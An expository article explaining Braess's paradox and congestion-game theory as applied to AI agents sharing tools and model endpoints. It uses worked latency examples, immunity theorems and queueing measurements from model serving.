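# Braess's paradox in agentic workflows and how to test for it

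## How an added road can slow every driver

Braess's paradox is a result in the mathematics of traffic, which the German mathematician Dietrich Braess published in 1968. If drivers choose their own routes and roads slow down as they fill, a new road can lengthen every driver's journey, including the journeys of those who use it. The number of cars and the width of the old roads stay the same, so the extra delay comes entirely from drivers changing routes after the new road opens.

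The same argument can apply to other systems in which many users choose for themselves among facilities that slow down under use. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) describes versions of it in queueing networks, electrical circuits and weights hanging from springs. AI agents are a newer candidate. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps and calls outside tools, such as a search service, a database or another model. When many agents share the same tools, one agent's calls can lengthen another agent's wait. Adding a tool, or a faster link between two tools, might then make every agent finish later instead of sooner. The evidence so far consists of theorems and laboratory games, with no known case from a deployed agent system.

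### Pigou, Wardrop and Braess

The idea that free choice of route can waste time is older than Braess's paradox. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described two roads between the same two points, with carts spreading over them until both were equally troublesome to drive. He observed that moving a few carts off the busier road could save the remaining carts much trouble while adding only a little on the other road. A well-chosen tax on the busier road could therefore improve on free choice.

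*Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) shows that Pigou meant the roads to illustrate a general claim about industries with rising costs, although later writers read the passage as the founding argument for congestion charges. Pigou's general claim was wrong. In 1924 the economist Frank Knight pointed out that a private owner of the busier road would charge an efficient price for it without any tax. Pigou left the roads out of his second edition, published the same year, and transport economists revived the example only in the 1950s. Both of Pigou's roads exist from the start, so the example shows that traffic can settle into a wasteful pattern, which is a weaker point than Braess's that an added road can slow every driver.

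In 1952, Wardrop precisely defined the settled pattern in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*. He asked how traffic would divide among several routes between one origin and one destination, and proposed two criteria. Under the first, journey times are equal on all routes in use, and an unused route would take longer. Under the second, the average journey time is as low as possible. Wardrop thought the first pattern was likely in practice, because traffic would tend to settle where "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route". The second was the efficient one, though the difference between the two was small in his hypothetical example with three alternative routes. He offered only a general approach for whole networks, in which routes can share stretches of road, and the paradox arises on such networks.

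Braess came to the problem without having read Wardrop. In *Preface to "On a Paradox of Traffic Planning"*, Nagurney and Boyce (2005) trace the 1968 paper to a seminar that W. Knödel gave in Münster the year before, when Braess was 29 and had just moved from theoretical physics to mathematics. In his later lecture slides, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess calls his ignorance of the literature lucky and recalls that he wanted to show how traffic under central control differs from traffic in which each driver picks a route. A counterintuitive example was a good way to show this.

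The example in *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (English translation by Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is small enough to check by hand. Its network has a start, a finish and two junctions in between. Each of the two original routes has one link that takes 10 time units per unit of traffic and one that takes 50 plus 1 per unit of traffic. With a total flow of six, three units take each route and every journey lasts 30 + 53 = 83. A cross link is then added between the junctions, with a travel time of 10 plus 1 per unit of traffic. At first the route over the cross link appears to take only 30 + 10 + 30 = 70, so drivers move to it until two units of traffic use each of the three routes and every journey lasts 92. The effect depends on the amount of traffic, since everyone takes the cross link and benefits at a flow of two, but nobody uses it at a flow of twenty.

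### The terms

The terms of congestion theory apply to agents with little change. A *resource* is anything agents share that can slow down under use, such as a tool, a pool of processors, a rate limit, or an *endpoint* (an address where agents can call a model or service). The *load* on a resource is the number of agents using it or the rate of requests it receives. Its *cost function* gives the delay or price at each load. A *route* is the set of resources one agent uses to finish its task, and the agent's *option set* is all the routes available to it.

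Together, these pieces make a *congestion game*, in which each agent picks a set of resources and the delay at each resource depends only on how many agents use it. If c_r(n_r) is the delay at resource r when n_r agents use it, an agent's total delay is the sum of c_r(n_r) over the resources it picks. A step that an agent runs on its own capacity adds a constant to that sum. *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox* (Fujishige, Goemans and colleagues, 2017) treats road networks as one special case among many, so the theory can also be used for software, where the resources need not form a map.

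An *equilibrium* is a state in which no agent can reduce its own delay by changing only its own route. With a finite number of agents, the check has to include the effect of the agent's own move. For example, an agent that moves to a resource with nine users becomes the tenth and faces the delay for ten. When there are so many agents that each one's effect is negligible, this correction disappears and the state is a *Wardrop equilibrium*, the equal-times pattern of 1952. An agent "prefers" a route if its way of choosing picks the one with less delay, which implies nothing about its inner life.

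The *price of anarchy* is the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the lowest total travel time that a central planner could achieve on the same roads. A value of 1 means that letting drivers choose their own routes adds no travel time.

### Eighteen agents and a converter

Amnon Rapoport and colleagues designed a version of Braess's network for laboratory work, with rounder numbers and eighteen players. *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) sets out its costs, and Goodyear, Guo and Johari had language models play it in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025). The same costs also describe an invented but plausible agent workflow.

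Eighteen agents each have to collect material from the web and then summarise it. They can do this in two ways:

- use a shared search tool, then a private summariser;
- use a private crawler, which fetches web pages directly, then a shared summariser.

With a shared tool, each agent waits 10 seconds for every agent using it, so nine agents wait 90 seconds each and eighteen wait 180. A private step always takes 210 seconds.

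If nine agents take each route, every agent needs 90 + 210 = 300 seconds. An agent that switched alone would be the tenth user of the other shared tool and need 100 + 210 = 310 seconds, so none switches. An uneven split does not last. With ten agents on one route and eight on the other, for example, any of the ten can cut its time from 310 seconds to 300 by moving. The even split is therefore the only stable one. It also gives the lowest total time possible with these two routes, 5,400 agent-seconds, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1.

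The developer now adds a converter that puts the search tool's output into a format the shared summariser accepts. The conversion takes almost no time. The converter is a *bridge option*, which lets an agent combine parts of two previously separate routes. The first agent to use it spends 90 seconds at the search tool, as before, and 100 seconds at the summariser, where it is the tenth user. It finishes in 190 seconds instead of 300. The nine agents already using the shared summariser each finish 10 seconds later than before.

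The other agents also save time by switching. A shared tool takes 180 seconds even when all eighteen agents use it, and the private step it replaces takes 210. An agent can replace the private summariser with the shared one and the private crawler with the shared search tool, and each swap saves it at least 30 seconds whatever the others do. All eighteen agents end up using both shared tools, and each needs 180 + 180 = 360 seconds.

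No agent gains by leaving this state. An agent that goes back to its private summariser still waits 180 seconds for the search tool and then spends 210 on the private step, for a total of 390 seconds, which is 30 more than if it had stayed. Going back to the private crawler also takes 390. Either switch would let each of the seventeen remaining agents finish 10 seconds sooner, but each agent compares only its own total times, so none of them switches.

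The change from 300 to 360 seconds does not look like a slowdown while it is happening. The table traces the change, assuming the agents not using the converter split evenly between the two old routes.

| Agents using the converter | Seconds for each of them | Seconds for each other agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 310 | 298 |
| 6 | 240 | 330 | 300 |
| 12 | 300 | 360 | 320 |
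| 18 | 360 | – | 360 |

In every row with both kinds of agent, those with the converter finish well ahead of those without it. With two users, the average time even improves slightly. Once twelve agents have switched, they are back at the 300 seconds they started from, while the other six take 360 seconds, a minute longer than before. Those six can still save time by switching, so they do, which removes the first twelve's remaining advantage.

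A planner who assigned the routes would keep the converter but let only two, three or four agents use it, which gives the lowest possible total of 5,360 seconds. The equilibrium total is 18 × 360 = 6,480 seconds, so the price of anarchy has risen from 1 to about 1.21. The paradox, by contrast, is the rise in each agent's equilibrium time from 300 seconds before the change to 360 after it. Under a planner, a new tool could never raise the total time, because the planner can always leave it idle. Nagurney and Nagurney make the same point about roads, where the paradox arises only if users choose their own routes.

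An informal agreement among the agents would not hold either. If eight of them stopped using the converter and four took each old route, the load on each shared tool would fall to fourteen. Each of the eight would finish in 350 seconds instead of 360. But any one of them could return to the converter alone and finish in 290.

### What counts as the paradox

Under the strict criterion, the paradox occurs when an added or improved option raises the equilibrium cost for every agent. Braess's network meets this criterion, since each driver's cost rises from 83 to 92, and so does the workflow above. Other definitions require only that the average cost rises or that some agents end up worse off. Fujishige and colleagues call the paradox "strong" when at least one player's cost goes up, which is still looser than the strict criterion, and "weak" when at least one resource becomes more costly.

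When all agents have the same option set and each is negligibly small, they all take the same time at equilibrium, so a higher average means every agent is slower. The definitions no longer match when agents have different tasks. Suppose the developer also runs agents that only reformat files, and the converter saves each of these 15 seconds. The original eighteen agents lose 60 seconds each, or 1,080 in total. Ten reformatting agents would save 150 seconds in total, so the overall average would rise. A hundred would save 1,500 seconds, so the average would fall, though the original eighteen would still each be a minute slower. Neither case is Braess's paradox in the strict sense, because the reformatting agents are faster in both. The developer may well want to accept the trade-off in the second case.

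A shared resource can slow down without any agent being harmed. With ten agents in the workflow instead of eighteen, five would take each of the old routes, and each agent would need 50 + 210 = 260 seconds. Once the converter is added, all ten use both shared tools and need 100 + 100 = 200 seconds. The delay at each shared tool has doubled, which satisfies the weak definition, but every agent finishes a minute earlier. A dashboard alert based on the weak form would therefore be a false alarm here. The weak form is still useful in proofs, because a system that is immune to it is also immune to the strong form.

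The loss in the eighteen-agent workflow depends on four conditions, and it disappears if any one of them fails. First, the converter must join halves of two existing routes, which draws every agent onto both shared tools. A wholly separate third route would only have taken load off them. Second, the shared tools must slow down as more agents use them. If each took 90 seconds however many agents used it, the converter would cut everyone's time from 300 seconds to 180. Third, each agent must minimise its own time. A dispatcher minimising the total would let at most four agents use the converter. Fourth, the agents must reach the equilibrium. Their time rises to 360 seconds if they notice the faster route and keep switching until nobody can gain, but agents that choose tools out of habit, or by the wording of a tool's description, could stop anywhere in the table.

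## Which sets of choices allow the paradox

The converter did harm because it joined halves of two separate routes. Many agent systems offer simpler choices, such as one model from a list, and some of these rule out the paradox. An option set is *immune* if adding a resource or making one faster never raises any agent's equilibrium time, whatever the delays, as long as no resource gets faster as its load grows. An option set that is not immune produces the paradox with some delays but not with many others.

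### One endpoint from a list

Suppose that many small agents each choose one endpoint from the same list and send their requests to it, and that the endpoints share no capacity. At equilibrium, every endpoint in use has the same delay, L seconds, and any idle endpoint would take at least as long. The operator then adds an endpoint, and the agents settle again at a common delay of M seconds.

The new response time, M, cannot be greater than the old one, L. Every endpoint on the list now takes at least M seconds, because agents would otherwise move to a quicker one. If M were greater than L, every endpoint that agents used before would now be slower, since each took exactly L seconds then. An endpoint with an unchanged latency function slows down only if its load rises, so each of these would now carry more requests than before. That is impossible, because together they already carried every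 request.

The same argument applies when an existing endpoint becomes faster, because that endpoint would need even more added load than the others to end up slower than before. With a finite number of agents, the endpoints on the list need not have exactly equal delays, but by a similar counting argument a new endpoint cannot raise the slowest agent's time. An operator that steers a large share of the requests is a different case, because it also takes into account the delay its requests cause one another.

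Agents often have different lists, for instance because some may use only endpoints in one region. Even then, a new or faster endpoint does not slow any of the old ones, so no group of agents loses. Suppose some old endpoints did become slower. They must have gained load in total, so some group must have moved requests from an endpoint f that did not slow down to an endpoint e that did. Both were on that group's list from the start, and the group used f before, so f was then at least as quick as e. Since only e has slowed down, f is now strictly quicker and nobody in the group would use e, which contradicts the move. Fujishige and colleagues give the example of packets that each join one of several permitted queues, where a queue that can serve μ packets a second and receives x has a mean delay of 1/(μ − x). The argument does not depend on this formula.

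Too many agents can still choose the same fast endpoint, as drivers do in Pigou's two-road example, but adding endpoints to the list cannot make the agents worse off.

### Stages, shortcuts and bridges

Most tasks take several calls. If the steps have a fixed order, the possible routes form a network in which each link is a call and each junction is a point the work has reached. *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2006) shows that when all users have the same start, finish and costs, the networks in which the paradox cannot occur are the *series-parallel* networks, which one can build from single links by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side.

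The list argument explains why these networks are safe. Alternatives that lie side by side behave like a list, so a faster link among them cannot raise their common delay, and the group acts as a single link that slows down under load. Every agent passes through all the parts that lie end to end, so their delays add up and they can also be treated as one link. Repeatedly combining links in these two ways shrinks the network to a single link, and an improvement anywhere inside cannot make that link slower. A workflow with three search tools followed by four summarisers is therefore immune if any search tool works with any summariser. A choice between one call to a large model and a chain of calls to two small ones is also immune.

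Braess's network has a cross link from the middle of one route to the middle of the other. No two of its links lie side by side or form a simple chain, so the network does not shrink in this way. Milchtaich proved that every network outside the series-parallel class contains this pattern, known as the Wheatstone network, and that any such network produces the paradox under some choice of delays. In his example, fast roads take 1 + 6x minutes and slow roads take 15 + 2x minutes, where x is the share of traffic on the road. Upgrading the cross road from slow to fast lengthens every journey from 20 minutes to 21.

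Shortcuts past a stage can create the same pattern. Consider a workflow with three steps: search, extract and summarise. Adding a tool that searches and extracts in one call gives agents an alternative to the first two steps, but the network is still series-parallel. The same is true if the only addition is a tool that extracts and summarises in one call. With both tools available, the workflow becomes Braess's network, and the ordinary extraction tool is its cross link. Suppose the search tool and the summariser each take 10 seconds per agent using them, each combined tool takes 210 seconds, and there are eighteen agents, as in the converter workflow. Cutting the extraction step from 120 seconds to almost nothing then raises every agent's time from 300 seconds to 360. Shortcuts avoid this problem if any two of them cover separate steps, or if one lies wholly within the other.

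Milchtaich's result assumes that users can travel a link in either direction, but an agent's steps can have a fixed order, such as searching before summarising. Chen, Diao and Hu (2016) extended his result to one-way links and to users with different starting points and destinations in *Network Characterizations for Excluding Braess's Paradox*. Fiorenza, Gorla and Salvo (2026) observe in *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* that adding a link can make a safe network vulnerable to the paradox but never makes a vulnerable network safe.

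Milchtaich's theorem also requires the delay of a route to be the sum of the delays of its parts. He shows what can happen when it isn't, using the example of visitors to a seaside town who choose between two beaches on Saturday and again on Sunday. The same numbers fit 100 agents that each search and then summarise. Each step has a fast tool, which takes 2 seconds per agent using it, and a slow tool, which takes 200 seconds plus 1 second per agent using it. If either search tool can be combined with either summarising tool, all the agents use both fast tools and need 200 + 200 = 400 seconds.

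Now suppose that passing results from the fast search tool to the fast summariser takes an extra 150 seconds. Half the agents pair the fast search tool with the slow summariser, the other half pair the slow search tool with the fast summariser, and everyone finishes in 100 + 250 = 350 seconds. Removing the extra delay would make every agent take 50 seconds longer. The handover between the two fast tools is a resource that only one combination uses, and speeding it up has the same effect as adding a bridge, even though the agents seem to pick one tool per stage. An agent that calls several tools at once also falls outside the theorem, because it waits only for the slowest of them.

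The theorem is also limited to comparing settled states under steady loads. Queues that build up and drain can behave differently. *Dynamic Atomic Congestion Games with Seasonal Flows* (2016) contains a series-parallel network in which a longer transit time on one link can reduce the worst equilibrium delay.

### The matroid theorem

An agent may choose a set of tools rather than a path through a network, as when it has to consult any three of seven databases. Fujishige and colleagues cover such choices too. They also allow several groups of agents with different option sets, as long as a shared resource has the same delay for all groups.

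The condition requires the minimal routes, meaning those that do not contain another complete route, to be the *bases* of a *matroid*. This means that for any two minimal routes X and Y, each resource that X has and Y lacks can be replaced with one that Y has and X lacks, and the result is still a minimal route. All minimal routes therefore contain the same number of resources.

"Any three of seven databases" has this property because an agent can replace one database with any other. "One tool per stage" has it too, because an agent can replace one summariser with another without changing the other stages. Fujishige and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which a company needs a different data centre for each of several areas and only certain data centres can serve each area. The possible selections also form a matroid, even though changing the data centre for one area may require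 changing those for other areas.

By the theorem, an option set is immune to the weak form of the paradox exactly when every group's minimal routes are the bases of a matroid. In that case, no resource becomes slower at equilibrium, regardless of group sizes or which nondecreasing delays apply, and the strong form cannot occur either.

The proof that matroids are safe from improvements turns on one exchange. Suppose that a tool improves and that some resource e becomes slower. Its load must have risen. The exchange property then guarantees a resource f with a lower load than before, such that some agents could have swapped f for e in the old equilibrium and some could swap e for f in the new one. Nobody wanted to make the swap in the old equilibrium, so f was no slower than e. Nobody wants to make the reverse swap in the new one, so e is no slower than f. Together with the rise in e's delay,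 this gives

f before ≤ e before < e after ≤ f after ≤ f before.

The last step holds because f carries less load than before and its delay function has not increased. The chain of inequalities would then make f's old delay less than itself, which is impossible, so e cannot have become slower.

The converter workflow fails the exchange test. One of its routes combines the search tool with the private summariser, and another combines the crawler with the shared summariser. If an agent on the first route drops the search tool, it can't complete a valid route with either tool from the second. The workflow did not offer the crawler with the private summariser, and taking the shared summariser would leave the agent with two summarisers and nothing to summarise. If the tools had worked in every combination from the start, the option set would have been a matroid. The resulting immunity to the paradox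 would have protected the agents from further slowdowns, but they would have needed 360 seconds from the start, because all eighteen would have used both shared tools.

The matroid condition can be stricter than necessary when agents choose between one call and a chain of calls. For example, agents might use either tool c alone or a chain of tools a and b. These routes have different sizes, so they cannot be the bases of a matroid. But if no other agents use a or b, the two tools always carry the same load and behave like one endpoint. The choice is then effectively between two single endpoints, which does meet the condition. This changes if a second group uses only b. When a becomes faster, more agents take the chain, and the second group waits longer for b.

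Fujishige and colleagues proved that when there are at least two groups, only matroids are immune to the strong form under every overlap between the groups' resources. They left open which option sets are immune when the overlap is fixed, as it is in a particular agent system. Chen, Wang and Yu (2026) answered this in *A Combinatorial Characterization of Immunity to the Strong Braess Paradox*, whose opening example is the chain with tools a and b.

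The method starts with a small improvement to a resource. As long as the same routes remain tied for fastest, a group's equilibrium time changes by a weighted sum of the changes in resource delays. Speeding up a resource helps the group if its weight is positive and harms the group if it is negative. In Braess's own network, the cross link has a weight of −9/13 while all three routes are in use, so cutting its fixed time from 10 to 9 raises every journey time from 92 to about 92.7. An option set is immune exactly when no weight can become negative, however steeply delays rise with load.

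Chen and colleagues turn this into a finite check. For one group, they take each set of routes that could tie for fastest under some positive delays and write it as a table with a row for each route, a column for each resource and an extra column of ones. The option set is immune if the linear dependence among the columns has a series-parallel structure for every such table. Every table must be checked because a smaller set of tied routes can fail even when the full option set passes.

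They also proved that the paradox never requires unusual delay functions. On any option set that is not immune, the strong form can occur with equal-sized groups, delays that rise linearly, and a cut in the fixed delay of a single resource.

The table below uses these results to classify common agent choices, assuming that calls run one after another and each tool has its own capacity. "Possible" means that some delays would lead to a loss.

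| What each agent chooses | Loss from a new or faster tool, if all agents have the same options | Loss to some group, if groups have different options |
|---|---|---|
| One model from a list | Impossible | Impossible |
| Any k of n tools | Impossible | Impossible |
| One tool per stage, in any combination | Impossible | Impossible |
| One call or a chain of calls | Impossible | Possible |
| Shortcuts past stages, without partial overlap | Impossible | Possible |
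| Shortcuts that partly overlap | Possible | Possible |
| Two routes with a bridge between them | Possible | Possible |

### Endpoints with hidden shared capacity

Two endpoints with different names may run on the same processors or count against the same rate limit. Load on one then slows the other, so the list argument no longer applies directly. The remedy is to treat the shared pool as a separate resource, include it in every route that uses it, and test the option set again.

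Often the answer stays the same. If the endpoints are only two names for one pool and add no delay of their own, the agents are choosing from a list of pools. If each endpoint has its own queue but draws on just one pool, the agents are choosing a pool and then an endpoint within it. That network is series-parallel, so the paradox still can't occur if all agents have the same options.

The paradox can occur when agents have different options. An example from a proof by Fujishige and colleagues can be adapted to 50 billing agents and 50 research agents. The billing agents depend on an endpoint whose pool takes 1 second per agent using it, so each waits 50 seconds. The research agents use a separate endpoint that always takes 100 seconds. The provider then gives the research agents a new endpoint, which adds no delay of its own but runs on the billing agents' pool. The research agents switch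 to it as long as the pool is faster than their old endpoint, until all 100 agents use the pool and each waits 100 seconds. The billing agents now wait twice as long. This is the strong form of the paradox but not the strict one, because the research agents wait no longer than before.

An endpoint that draws on two pools can produce the paradox in the strict sense. Suppose eighteen agents choose between two endpoints, one using pool A and the other pool B. As in the converter workflow, each pool takes 10 seconds per agent using it, and each endpoint adds a fixed 210 seconds. If the provider adds a third endpoint that uses both pools and has no fixed delay, every agent's time rises from 300 seconds to 360. The agents see only a list with one more entry, and they would need a record of which endpoints use which pools to recognize the danger.

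### Learning of a tool that already exists

In the theorems for new tools, adding a tool means that its delay falls from prohibitively high to its actual value for every agent that has the tool among its options. Listing an existing tool in a registry is different because it gives some agents an option that others already use, without making any tool faster. The same is true when an administrator gives more agents permission to use a tool.

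Even when each agent picks one endpoint from a list, telling more agents about an endpoint can slow down those that already knew it. Suppose that ten agents know only endpoint A, two know only endpoint B, and the wait at each endpoint is 10 seconds times the number of agents using it. The ten wait 100 seconds and the two wait 20. Once the ten learn of B, six agents use each endpoint and everyone waits 60 seconds.

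When agents learn of a new endpoint for their list, their own requests cannot become slower as a result. If they did, every endpoint these agents had used before would now be slower. All their requests were already on those endpoints, so the extra load there would have to come from other groups. But the other groups' lists have not changed, and by the earlier argument they would not move from an endpoint that has not slowed down to one that has.

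*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) studies this question for drivers who learn of more roads from a navigation app. In the informational paradox, one group of drivers learns of additional links and ends up with a longer journey, while the other groups' knowledge stays the same. Ordinary Braess's paradox is the special case with only one group. The informational paradox cannot occur on networks made of blocks joined end to end, where every route through a block has at least one link that no other route through it uses. On every other network, it occurs for some choice of link delays. A list of options is a single block of this kind, and a workflow that uses one tool per stage is a series of them.

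With one tool per stage, each group therefore gains from its own new access, but the gains need not add up. For example, suppose the 100 agents with fast and slow tools for searching and summarising are split into two groups. The 50 legal agents may use the fast search tool but not the fast summariser, while the 50 sales agents may use the fast summariser but not the fast search tool. All the agents may use the slow tools. The administrator then lifts one restriction at a time.

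| Access to the fast tools | Seconds for legal agents | Seconds for sales agents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal: search; sales: summariser | 350 | 350 |
| Legal: both; sales: summariser | 300 | 450 |
| Both groups: both tools | 400 | 400 |

Each permission, when granted, saves its recipients 50 seconds and slows the other group by 100. After both changes every agent is 50 seconds slower than at the start, a loss in the strict sense. The example adapts Milchtaich's, replacing heavy tolls with access restrictions. He proved that when delays or access can differ from person to person, such a loss for everyone is impossible only in networks where every route has a link of its own. A list meets this condition, but two stages with two tools each do not. The matroid theorem does not contradict this, because it assumes that each group's options stay fixed and that everyone has the same delay at a shared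 tool.

In a slightly larger workflow, a single registry entry can harm every agent, including those that learn from it. An example from Acemoglu and colleagues can be translated into a workflow with 325 research agents and 100 support agents, all of which have to parse a document and then check the result. Every agent knows of an all-in-one service that does both steps in one call. The research agents also know of the slow parser and the shared checker, and use the two together. The support agents also know of the fast parser and a private checker. The research agents then learn of the fast parser from the registry.

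| Tool | Delay in seconds with n agents | Agents before | Agents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow parser | 30 + 0.4n | 75 | 0 |
| Fast parser | 0.2n | 100 | 150 |
| Shared checker | 8n/15 | 75 | 150 |
| Private checker | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| All-in-one service | 0.4n | 250 | 275 |

Before the change, every agent needs 100 seconds, whichever route it takes. The research agents then stop using the slow parser, and more of them take the two-step route because it now starts with the fast parser. This slows the fast parser for the support agents, which all move to the all-in-one service. That service slows down too, and the system settles with every agent needing 110 seconds, even though the registry has neither added nor removed capacity.

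Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the informational paradox is hard to rule out in practice, because few real networks belong to the safe class. Their theorem shows that some delays could produce losses in the other networks, but it doesn't estimate how often losses occur. More networks are safe in one common situation, where only one group lacks full knowledge of the network and then learns of every link. That group can lose only if the network is not series-parallel. So a registry that shows the last uninformed agents the complete catalogue is safer for them than one that reveals tools a few at a time.

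## How delays at tools and model endpoints depend on load

The converter workflow had exactly eighteen agents, and the delay at its shared tools rose linearly with load. In real systems, load varies from hour to hour, and few tools slow down linearly.

### The range of demand that produces a loss

Suppose N agents run the converter workflow. Without the converter, half of them use each shared tool, so each agent needs 10 × N/2 + 210 = 5N + 210 seconds. (If N is odd, this is very close to the average.) With the converter, every agent uses both shared tools and needs 20N seconds, as long as a shared tool with all N agents on it is no slower than the private step that could replace it. This is true when 10N ≤ 210, or for at most 21 agents.

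When there are between 21 and 42 agents, some return to private steps until each shared tool has about 21 users and takes 210 seconds, the same as a private step. Every route then takes 420 seconds. An agent uses one shared tool on an old route and two with the converter, so a total of 42 uses across the shared tools means that 42 − N agents use the converter. At 42 agents, this number reaches zero. Above 42, the shared tools are slower than the private steps even when agents split evenly between the old routes, and the time is 5N + 210 seconds with or without the converter.

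| Agents | Seconds each without the converter | Seconds each with the converter | Agents using the converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 260 | 200 | 10 |
| 14 | 280 | 280 | 14 |
| 18 | 300 | 360 | 18 |
| 21 | 315 | 420 | 21 |
| 30 | 360 | 420 | 12 |
| 42 | 420 | 420 | 0 |
| 50 | 460 | 460 | 0 |

The converter saves time below 14 agents, adds time between 14 and 42, and goes unused above 42. The loss is largest at 21 agents, where the work takes 4/3 as long as it would without the converter. A developer who tested the converter with only 10 agents would have no reason to expect a loss at 18.

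Braess's own network has a similar range. Its cross link starts to do harm at a flow of about 2.6 and is no longer used once the flow reaches 8 8/9. In *The negation of the Braess paradox as demand increases*, Nagurney derived a formula for the upper limit in networks whose delays rise linearly with traffic. Increasing traffic to that limit doesn't solve the problem, because the harm ends only when the old routes have become as slow as the route through the cross link.

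### Queues

In a queue, each additional agent adds more delay than the one before, whereas a linear delay function adds the same amount for each. The standard model has a single server that handles one request at a time, with random arrivals and service times. Its mean delay is 1/(capacity − load), as in the packet example above. A server that can complete 10 requests a second takes an average of 0.2 seconds per request at a load of 5 requests a second, 1 second at 9, and 10 seconds at 9.9. At 10 or more, it has no steady delay because the queue keeps growing for as long as the load lasts.

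Braess's paradox does not require delay to rise linearly with load. Cohen and Kelly's *A paradox of congestion in a queuing network* (1990) gives an example in which added capacity raises the mean transit time for everyone. In that example, as described in Kameda's *Models of Paradoxical Coincident Cost Degradation in Noncooperative Networks*, each of two routes has one queue and one fixed delay of 2 seconds, and a new link with a fixed delay of 1 second lets requests pass through both queues instead.

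Suppose that each queue can complete 10 requests a second and that 16 requests arrive every second. Without the link, each queue receives 8 requests a second and takes 0.5 seconds, so every request takes 2.5 seconds. The first requests to use the link take 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 seconds, so more requests use it until each queue receives 9 a second. Each queue then takes 1 second, and all three routes take 3 seconds. Raising the load on each queue from 80% to 90% of capacity doubles the time a request spends there.

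With these numbers, the link increases delay when total arrivals are between about 8.3 and 18 requests a second. At the lower end of that range, each queue runs at little more than 40% of capacity before the link opens. The link then sends every request through both queues, which doubles their load. A bridge option can therefore slow down a shared tool that looks half idle. Kameda notes that the increase in delay is always less than 50% in this family of examples.

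Language-model requests also vary in length, and this variation lengthens the average wait. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) treats a model server as a queue with general service times, where the wait depends on both the mean and the mean square of the service time. If all requests took equally long, the wait before service would be half that in the standard model at the same load. An agent whose model reasons at length adds more to other agents' waits than one that requests a short answer, so counting agents can understate the load.

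### Measured delays in model serving

Recent measurements support both the straight line and the queueing curve, depending on how one counts load. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) found that the average time per request, L, closely follows

L = C₁ + C₂ × B,

where B is the number of requests in progress, C₁ is a fixed time and C₂ is the extra time for each request in progress. In a stable system, B equals the arrival rate times L. Substituting this gives

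L = C₁ / (1 − C₂ × arrival rate),

which has the same form as the delay of a single-server queue. For illustration, let C₁ be 2 seconds and C₂ 0.05 seconds. At 10 requests a second, each takes 4 seconds and 40 are in progress. At 18 requests a second, each takes 20 seconds and 360 are in progress.

The straight line suits a fixed group of agents that each wait for an answer before moving on, as in the converter workflow, while the curve suits a stream of new tasks that keep arriving however long the wait. Routing software can use the straight line directly. For example, the router in *Accuracy Is Speed* (2026) estimates a model's delay from the length of the new request plus 0.7 times the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model is already processing or has queued.

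The fitted formula held across model sizes and architectures, but only below saturation. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, were faster at low load than the formula predicted. *Mind the Delay* (2026) tested a somewhat different model of a server, in which a limited number of requests share the processor and the rest wait. With Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on one H100 processor, about 25 requests ran at a time, and the delays predicted with a limit of 25 closely matched the measured delays as load grew.

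Near saturation, small differences in capacity have large effects. *LLMRunner* (2026) reports a sweep of request rates in which the mean time to first token stayed between about 30 and 90 milliseconds, but the server saturated above 53 requests per second with medium-length prompts.

*A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) compared two serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, on agent workloads. At an offered load of 1.68 requests a second, SGLang kept pace and vLLM fell slightly behind. SGLang completed only 4.6% more requests, but the wait for the first token was about ten times as long on vLLM, because a server that falls behind builds up a backlog. By a simple calculation, a request that arrives ten minutes into a run with a 4.6% shortfall waits about 28 seconds. That calculation overestimated the effect by a factor of 1.6 on average,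 because some agents wait for an answer before sending their next request.

In this overloaded range, the wait depends on how long the test has been running, so a given load has no single delay. The theorems do not apply here because they compare settled states. If an operator compares two tool sets during an overload, the measured delays may mostly reflect the length of the test.

### Batching and shared caches

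A model server processes requests together in a batch. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) models a server in which each request's speed depends on how many others are in the batch, and the total completion rate levels off once the batch reaches its maximum size. Further requests wait in a queue. Well below the maximum, delay may barely increase with load.

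The immunity theorems still hold when a tool's delay is flat over some range of loads, because they require only that delay never falls as load grows. Even in option sets that are not immune, a new option can only save time if every shared tool stays within its flat range before and after the change. Harm becomes possible when the new option pushes a shared tool out of that range.

Shared caches are a more serious problem for the theory. Many agent requests begin with the same long instructions, and a server can store its intermediate results for that text and reuse them. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling requests across servers, uses the standard queueing formula but lets the service rate depend on this reuse. A request sent to a server without the stored results takes longer to process, which lowers that server's effective capacity.

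The order in which a model endpoint serves requests can greatly affect latency. In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) designed a system in which users bid for earlier service while requests with the same opening text stay together. When they let bids alone decide the order, cache reuse fell sharply and average latency rose by up to twelve times.

An endpoint might therefore get faster as more agents with the same instructions use it, because their requests keep the stored results in memory. Harris and colleagues varied the order of requests but not their number, so their experiment does not show how large this effect is. Agents with different instructions can slow the endpoint down by pushing one another's results out of memory. In both cases the delay depends on which agents use the endpoint, whereas in a congestion game it depends only on how many do.

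If an endpoint's delay falls as its load rises, speeding up another endpoint can slow everyone down, even when agents only choose one endpoint from a list. Suppose that many small agents choose between two endpoints, and let x be the share of requests that goes to the first. The first endpoint slows down under load and takes 40 + 200x seconds. The second relies on its cache and takes 100 + 100x seconds, so it gets slower as agents leave it. At equilibrium, x is 0.6 and everyone waits 160 seconds. If the operator cuts the first endpoint's fixed delay from 40 seconds to 20, more agents move to it until x reaches 0.8 and everyone waits 180 seconds.

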